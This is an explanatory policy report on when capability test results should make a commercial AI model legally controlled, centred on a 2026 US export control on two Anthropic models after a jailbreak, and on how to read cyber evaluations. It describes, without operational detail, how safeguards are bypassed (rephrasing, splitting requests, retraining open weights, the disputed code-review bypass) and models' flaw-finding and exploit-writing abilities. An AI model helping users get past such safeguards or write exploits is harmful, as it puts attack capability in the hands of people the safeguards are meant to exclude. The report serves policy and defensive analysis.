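# When test results should make a commercial AI model a legally controlled asset

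## What it means to reclassify a model, and what would set it off

Reclassifying an AI model means changing its legal or security status, from an ordinary commercial product to one under special restrictions, because of what people have found it can do. US law already puts dangerous germs, some lasers and aircraft electronics, and most of the science of nuclear weapons in special categories, each with its own test for what belongs there. Restrictions on commercial AI are more recent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how the US government put an export control on two models from the developer Anthropic in June 2026, three days after one of them went on general release. Such steps reflect a worry that a model sold to write software or explain biology may also give serious help to someone who wants to break into a hospital's network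 or grow a pathogen.

### The model, its weights and the ways to reach it

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about law. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text and images through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. The final connection strengths are numbers called the model's weights.

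According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

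Customers usually buy more than a model's weights. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no commonly accepted line between model and system. They count weights and source code as the model and everything else as the system. A statute that restricts "the model" has to draw this line, because the parts outside the model may provide some of the dangerous ability and nearly all of the protection against misuse.

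Under hosted access, customers send requests to the model over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off an account, or change the product for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Small firms and researchers gain a lot from this because they can adapt the model to a neglected language or keep patients' records on their own machines. A hosting site may later take the file down, which stops casual users, but copies will survive elsewhere. Reclassifying an open-weight model after release can therefore slow its spread but cannot reverse it. Theft would put a hosted model in much the same position. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

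### How testers find out what a model can do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous field, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do harm. Capability evaluations matter more for reclassification because a human attacker supplies the intent. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. It defines extreme harm as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a high threshold, and a legislator could reasonably choose a lower one.

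Such a test can understate a model's abilities, because the model may refuse a blunt request or fail at a task it could manage with better instructions. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, using careful prompts, added tools, more computing time and further training. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing with and without the added tools and filters, and at several stages of development, because safety training can hide the underlying model's abilities in the finished product. A low score may therefore reflect either a weak model or weak elicitation, and a regulator cannot tell which from the score alone. High scores are harder to explain away, but they can also mislead, because some models' training data included the test questions.

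Even a genuine high score doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other help they could get. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. A model could do very well on a written virology exam and still offer little uplift if a search engine would help as much or if the main obstacle is getting materials.

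Safeguards are measures meant to stop a capable model from being useful to the wrong people. Developers train models to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and limit who gets access. They usually combine several of these so that one failure is not fatal. Bypassing safeguards means getting the help they are meant to withhold. Attackers mostly do this to a hosted model by changing how they ask, for instance by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps (a "jailbreak"). If the model is open-weight, they can retrain it to stop refusing. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report* series, Bengio (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

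A bypass lets more people use a model's abilities without adding to them. "This model can find and exploit serious software flaws" and "members of the public can get it to do so" are therefore separate findings that call for different remedies. A developer can fix a hosted model's filter for all users at once, but the ability remains in the weights, and anyone who stole them would have it.

### Three legal changes that go by similar names

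Talk of "classifying", "controlling" or "restricting" a model runs together three legal changes that bind different people and leave different things alone.

| Legal change | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making information secret | People with authorised access; for nuclear weapons information, private producers as well | Disclosure to anyone without authorisation | Use by cleared people; open use of declassified information |
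| Requiring a licence to export or share | Whoever would send the item abroad or release it to a foreign person | Doing so without the licence the rules require | Sharing inside the country with citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons; licensed transfers |
| Imposing security duties | Whoever holds the item, such as the developer | Holding it without the required protection | Sale and ordinary use, while the holder meets the duties |

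Secrecy rules apply to information wherever it is held. An American official ordinarily has to decide that information is secret, under standards that presidents set by executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) notes that Congress created a separate system for nuclear information. Under the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition, the "Restricted Data" in that system includes all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. A guide on the Federation of American Scientists' website describes such data as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it is created. But if a private person produced the information without a government contract, a regulation in the eCFR, the online federal code, still requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine its status in writing.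 A test report that explains how to bring out a dangerous ability could plausibly be kept secret, but secrecy is much harder to imagine for a product with millions of users.

A licence requirement applies to a transfer and depends on who receives it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), part of the Commerce Department's export rules, covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also covers a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Under the Bureau's companion rule, *§ 734.15 Release*, letting a foreign colleague inspect the code, or explaining it aloud, can count as a release. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* guidance says the deemed-export rule does not apply to citizens, permanent residents and those with protected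 status. An American customer may therefore keep a product that a foreign engineer in the same office is not allowed to see. A laboratory with a staff list can apply this rule tolerably well. But a company selling hosted access to the public may have no reliable way of telling which customers are foreign persons, so a licence rule aimed at foreigners can lead it to shut off access for everyone.

Security duties let the product stay on the market but regulate how its holder secures it. Heim and Koessler describe how the European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the largest models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, test the model, and report serious incidents. Such duties address the risk of theft but do little to stop a paying customer who has found a way past the filters.

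The status that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created in June 2026 is none of the three. The government uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the review is voluntary and stops short of licensing. The label itself prohibits nothing, and because it depends only on cyber ability, it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly capable in biology.

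### Why a general model fits badly

All three legal forms work best on things whose purpose and properties are fairly settled, and those of a general-purpose model are not. The same weights may help a hospital summarise notes, a programmer repair code and an attacker find a way into a system. Uses overlap even within one field, because defenders need to be able to find a software flaw in order to fix it. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that together affect billions of users. Restricting one of those models because of what it can do in virology also takes it away from people who use it for unrelated work.

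Hosted access gives the regulator an advantage it lacks with germs and blueprints, because the developer can, in principle, withdraw a single function or close the product to one group of customers and leave the rest running. Whether that is enough depends on how well the filters work.

A model can also become more capable after release. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was many months old when researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step significantly raised its performance, with no change to its weights. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Training computation was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so such an improvement equals roughly one to two years of ordinary growth, and it can come while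 the product is on sale.

Outsiders can supply some of the gain themselves, for example by adding scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks. According to Anthropic, as cited by RUSI, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model with custom scaffolding in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A pre-release test of the model alone could easily have understated what it would do with that scaffolding.

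Shevlane and colleagues conclude that developers should review models continuously and be free to adjust or end a deployment at any time. Changing a model's legal status is a more serious step. A rule that allows the change only before release will miss abilities that appear later, but a change after release will sometimes affect a product that clinics and firms have built into their daily work. A rule that ignores this disruption will be hard to use.

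### What could serve as the trigger

A trigger is the finding or event that starts reclassification under a rule. The simplest candidate is size, measured by the number of computing operations used in training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the EU's act presumes serious risk above 10^25. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds because a developer can estimate the number before training starts and outsiders can check it. But they would use the thresholds only as a first filter, and base the measures that follow on capability evaluations. That seems right, because a count of operations can help a government choose which models to examine but is too crude to justify taking one off the market.

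A trigger that depends on ability could be a score above a set level, a measured uplift, a bypass that exposes a known ability, or evidence of actual misuse. It could also be a failure to rule out a danger, which drafters may overlook. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger is a much lower bar than proving it, and a voluntary policy can adopt that bar more readily than a law with penalties can.

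### Five decisions for a rule

Anyone who drafts a rule for reclassifying models has to settle the following:

1. What evidence counts. The rule must say whether a test score is enough or uplift is necessary, how much elicitation has to stand behind a result, and what happens when testers can neither show a danger nor exclude it.
2. What the rule restricts. The candidates are the weights, hosted access for some or all customers, particular kinds of output, and the test report itself.
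3. What legal form the restriction takes: secrecy, a licence requirement, security duties, or some mixture.
4. How to keep developers testing. Their own researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it, so a government leans heavily on their results. If a bad result can cost a company its product, the company has a reason to look less hard.
5. How the decision is made and undone. Somebody must have the authority to act, a deadline to meet and a procedure for lifting the restriction. At the end of 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year or less, so a restriction with no end date may outlive the period in which it keeps the ability out of anyone's hands.

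## How the United States restricted two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The controls lasted eighteen days. Commerce acted under export law, although ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary process for such models.

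### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the status of covered frontier model but left officials to work out how it would operate. It gave three officials sixty days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and determine the threshold at which a model qualifies: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of the civilian cyber-defence agency). The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or ruling on a particular model. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate",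 so a company has no right to see how its model scored.

Developers take part voluntarily. They can give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days and ask whether a model still in development qualifies. They can also help officials choose the trusted partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. According to an article on Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

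The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute, and the order invokes none.

The sixty days ran until 1 August, so neither the benchmark nor the voluntary framework was due yet in the second week of June, when officials first had to decide what to do about a particular model.

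### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general release with much stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block those that look like harmful cyber work. The company set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past what the classifiers block would still gain little of use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking these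 safeguards before launch, and none found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens a wide range of cyber abilities at once. Anthropic had warned at launch that no safeguard was likely to withstand every attempt.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the government's letter by raising concerns with the White House.

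That letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person worldwide, with no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The nonprofit, which is suing for records, cites a customer's complaint for that figure in the court brief. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

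The shutdown affected many more people than the foreigners named in the letter. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he described the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

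### The letter and its legal grounds

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. Commerce normally creates a new control by writing a regulation, often after publishing a proposal and taking comments. An "is informed" letter requires none of these steps. It takes effect immediately, binds only the company that receives it and need not be public. Rozenshtein notes that Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

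The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal grounds for the June letter in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). There are two:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises Commerce to establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a person that specific exports need a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

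Both grounds are plausible, but both have gaps. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce did not identify that item in its letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person, and the firm knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Commerce had also never before treated the use of a hosted model as an export, and lawyers dispute that reading.

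### Two accounts of one bypass

David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's side. The table shows his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, alongside Anthropic's.

| Point in dispute | Sacks's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave a user | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | A small number of minor, already known flaws, and one demonstration of an exploit |
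| How the technique worked | A "highly credible trusted partner" demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's guardrails | In essence, asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws |
| What happened before the letter | Officials asked the company to fix the problem or pull the model, and it refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence; neither public statement mentions such a request |
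| Whether other models could do the same | Not addressed | Yes, including much weaker ones |

Part of the dispute is factual. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown said the bypass unlocked the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said the flaws were already known. Its own description became slightly more serious between 12 June, when its statement mentioned only finding flaws, and 30 June, when its account also mentioned exploit code.

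The more important question is how much of the underlying model's ability the bypass exposed. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. "Cyber weapon" is a fair description if the bypass gave the public that ability. But if it gave them only what a cheap older model already offers, the shutdown mostly hurt people who weren't attackers.

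Anthropic has the better evidence on this point. It reran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. However, the comparison shows only that the examples in the report were easy. The same bypass might still work on harder targets, and neither side has described a test of that.

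Earlier disputes between Anthropic and the government made the facts harder for outsiders to judge. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the control, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber ability.

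Critics therefore saw the restrictions as punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought them on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," said Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to one company or extreme caution about security. No findings had been published, so nobody else outside the government could tell either.

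### How the controls came off

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense only if the decision depended on who would use it. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

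Meanwhile Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and hands the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The price is that Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company also made several commitments:

- It will give government evaluators earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release.
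- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up dedicated teams and set aside computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

Some of these extended work already under way. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick explained on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

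Accounts differ slightly on whether the bureau withdrew the controls completely. Protect Democracy says it did, while S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal. Anthropic reported that both models were available again on 1 July, but it had said a day earlier that it was still coordinating with the government on opening Mythos 5 to more partners. The government therefore seems to have kept some influence over who gets that model after the legal control ended.

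### Who checked the decision

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the rules did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that for "is informed" letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement without consulting the other departments, although they review the licence applications that follow.

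Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests models. Anthropic, however, says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The two statements could both be true, because strong safeguards on a very capable model may still leave a risk that officials won't accept. Outsiders can't check whether officials reasoned this way without CAISI's findings.

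A court might have obtained those findings. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its product on Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the claim that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other law. Legion asked the judge to throw out the directive and said it would seek an order suspending it in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the suit.

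The controls ended a week later, so little remained of what Legion had asked the court to undo. No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the case is still pending. Commerce's reading of its powers remains untested, and the bureau can send another such letter at any time.

Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in committee how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, and that any developer tempted to depart from the June order now knew that.

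### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 exemption, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited group of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process for future model releases". The government issued no public order and required no licence. OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026). Later that month, Google said it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

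OpenAI's delay was short, at thirteen days, and its product then stayed on sale without interruption. Compared with Anthropic's experience, cooperation looks like the easier course, which is why critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Washington think tank FAI, argued on the day of OpenAI's announcement that the June order had in practice created involuntary licensing. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it in much the same way. The charge goes further than the order's wording, which forbids nothing, but Kessler's answer to Bera gives it some support.

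The administration finished the order's voluntary framework around 1 August and decided not to publish it. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went through it at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the models covered, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained unknown to the public and to much of the industry. What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from the news site Axios, whose reporting Protect Democracy summarises in its brief:

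- The framework covers closed models that have advanced abilities and might endanger national security, though it apparently defines neither of those two conditions clearly.
- Open-source models fall outside it altogether.
- During the 30-day review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees have restricted use of it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

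If this reporting is right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because the release can't be undone. Restricting the developer's own staff is also strange. It reduces the risk of a leak, but for up to a month it limits testing by the people who know the model best.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September, arguing that the June order classifies only the benchmarking method. An unnamed White House official had told Axios that being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" such material. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, citing national security among its grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration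 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of early November there was no sign of a court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

The list of withheld records includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message dates from 25 June, so officials were approving customers more than a month before the framework existed. The government cited a draft executive order on AI security from May as the framework's legal authority.

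The secrecy affects start-ups more than large companies, because a start-up cannot plan for a review whose terms it has never seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the document are large, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants it published.

### What the procedure lacked

Officials had reason to act quickly because a possible cyber weapon was on general release, and the "is informed" letter exists to let them do that. But the procedure behind the June control lacked four things that could have made the control easier to defend.

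The restriction had no stated threshold. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. The order's benchmark was not ready, and it would not have provided such a standard anyway. It measures what a model can do, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so it could not show whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would rate low on the first two criteria. It might well rate high on the last, since asking a model to read code and fix the flaws is a fairly obvious idea. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also publish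 a control in a holding category of its export list, once it has identified the technical features that worry it, so that every developer could see what was controlled.

There was also no shared test record. The letter contained no specifics, and Anthropic says the evidence it had received by 12 June was verbal. If Commerce had attached Amazon's report and CAISI's assessment, even confidentially, the company could have run its comparison with other models before the shutdown, and officials could have told it which harder tests they wanted to see.

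Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had notice of the restriction. If officials did ask it to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and it refused, it had some warning, though there is no public record of what they asked or how long they gave it. Its customers had no warning, and giving them one would not have led to stockpiling, the usual objection to advance notice, because users of a hosted model have nothing to stockpile. The main risk of waiting was that attackers would have a few more days to try the technique. Whether that risk was acceptable depends on how serious the bypass was, which a test record would have helped to establish.

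Finally, nobody outside the talks knew what would end the control. Anthropic built a classifier, which anyone can test against the reported technique. It also offered staff, computing power and early access to later models, which have little to do with the bypass. Lutnick's "alignment" with US interests could refer to any or all of these. A developer in the same position next year will not know whether repairing the safeguard is enough.

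## Judging whether a cyber or biology result is strong enough to act on

Much of the June dispute between Commerce and Anthropic was about what one demonstration proved, and most findings about dangerous abilities can be disputed in the same way. Researchers published careful tests in 2026 that could fairly be headlined "AI takes over corporate network" and "AI gives amateur virologists no edge," but an official couldn't decide from either headline whether to change a model's legal status.

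### Four questions to ask of any result

An official with a result on the desk should ask:

1. Was the elicitation strong enough to show the model's limit?
2. Did the testers run the model with its safeguards or without them?
3. What could the same people do with other available models, or with none?
4. How far is the test task from real harm?

Weak elicitation and active safeguards make a model look less capable than it is, while a missing comparison makes it look more dangerous. Artificial tasks usually exaggerate the danger too, because their designers tend to leave out obstacles that a real attacker would meet. Reviewers therefore need to look hard at elicitation and safeguards when a score is reassuring, and at comparison and realism when it is alarming. A reviewer who wants a particular outcome can bias the conclusion by checking for only one of these two kinds of error.

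### What Mythos Preview did in testing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times. The model found nearly all the flaws without human steering. It also wrote many exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

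Anthropic kept its strongest model off the market and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. According to *Section 1* of an outside reader's notes on the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes about a model), Anthropic restricted access on its own judgement because of the model's cyber ability, though neither its formal safety policy nor any threshold required this.

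The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some were "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

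A few weeks later AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, and ran both ranges again.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

The product's name had not changed. A test result therefore applies only to one version of a model, and a rule that assigns legal status by product name will sometimes rely on tests of a weaker version than the one customers now have.

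### Whether the tests found the limit

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

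To keep results comparable over time, AISI gives each model simple supporting software and only 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI accepts that these limits understate what models can do. Mythos Preview still completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate where the models start to fail. On the cyber ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising when the models reached that limit.

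A regulator can use these scores to show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not that it stays below some higher threshold. Finding the limit would take harder tasks and larger budgets, and an attacker may well have the budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for two earlier Claude models, so a criminal group could afford many runs.

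Safeguards can hide even more of a model's ability than a small test budget does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 hands risky requests to Opus 4.8, so testers who gave Fable 5 a hacking test with the safeguards running would partly have been testing the older model. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to complete whole attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to figures in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

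An official needs a model's score without safeguards to judge the risk from theft, and its score with safeguards to judge the risk from ordinary access. The disputed bypass of June 2026 fell somewhere between these two cases, so reporting only one of the scores could not have settled the dispute.

### What other models could already do

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws together with its ability to exploit them. Epoch AI separated the two to judge how much the model added to what earlier models could do.

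The evidence on exploits is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into one index. Scores had risen at a steady rate since early 2025, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but newer and harder tests show a big gap between the two models. Sceptics who saw no gap had often looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models were close to the maximum score.

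The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. No available test of that skill was hard enough to separate the leading models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise does not prove that models became much more capable, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits and the organisations were searching much harder than before. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

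The data-transfer software curl allows a partial comparison with older tools, because its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over the code before trying Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Either the older tools were nearly as good, or curl had few flaws left to find. Overall, Epoch AI believes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter. These gains help anyone short of expert staff, but they are smaller than they appear from the number of flaws found.

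In June, more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift its controls. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks", as Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The public evidence mostly supports their claim about finding flaws but not their claim about exploits, at least for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received.

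Whether a result is strong enough to act on can depend on the baseline. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, completing more than twice as many attacks as Opus 4.8. The improvement looks modest against Mythos Preview, which scored 29.2%, but the public never had access to that model. For most attackers in June, the relevant baseline was a model already on general sale, such as Opus 4.8.

A rule that always compares a new model with the last one also lets developers reach any level of capability in small steps, none of which will look large enough to act on. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with freely downloadable models on a stated date, avoids this. Someone has to keep moving the date forward, though, or the rule will eventually restrict models that are no better than what anyone can download.

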